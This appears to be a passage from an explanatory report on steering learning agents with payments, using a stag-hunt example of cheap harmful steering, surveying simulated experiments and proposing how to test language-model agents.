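In the stag hunt, harming the agents costs less than helping them. Suppose both agents hunt with probability 0.9, but the designer profits if they gather. The designer can offer 1.1 to an agent that gathers while the other hunts, which makes gathering the better action whatever the partner does. At a learning rate of 0.01, lowering both agents' probability of hunting below 2/3 costs about 107 in total, and they then move to mutual gathering without further payments. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 2/3 with the offer of 2.1 to lone hunters costs about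 609.

The harmful scheme passes the withdrawal test, because mutual gathering is a stable equilibrium. It also pays the agents at every step and never forces them to do anything. The harm shows up only when their returns are compared with what they would have earned without the designer, so the test should record each agent's return separately.

### What researchers have tested

Most experiments on steering use small games and simulated learners. Huang and colleagues used at most ten agents, and Canyakmaz and colleagues used at most three actions per player. Zhang and colleagues used larger games, but their main tests relied on a single learning algorithm, as did those of Yorulmaz and Başar. Mguni and colleagues steered 2,000 agents, but these were also simulated.

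Work on related incentive problems has similar limits. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proposes a mechanism for a principal and an agent in a Markov decision process that first estimates which payments work and then uses them to raise total welfare. The evidence that it works in practice comes from simulations. The London study is closer to real behaviour because it uses real trips, but it simulates how people would respond to subsidies.

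Simulated learners respond to every payment as the researchers programmed them to, but people may respond differently. Araldo and colleagues point out that real incentives are sometimes too weak to change behaviour. They also cite evidence that some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy meant for the under-employed, which is the kind of manipulation the theory predicts.

Language-model agents would be easier to test than people in one respect, because a designer could restart them from the same point and repeat the run. But an agent that adapts by rereading a record of earlier rounds has a long memory, and its next move may depend on the wording of the designer's offer as well as the amount. A trial should therefore vary the length of the record and the wording of the offer, and include agents instructed to collect as much money as possible.
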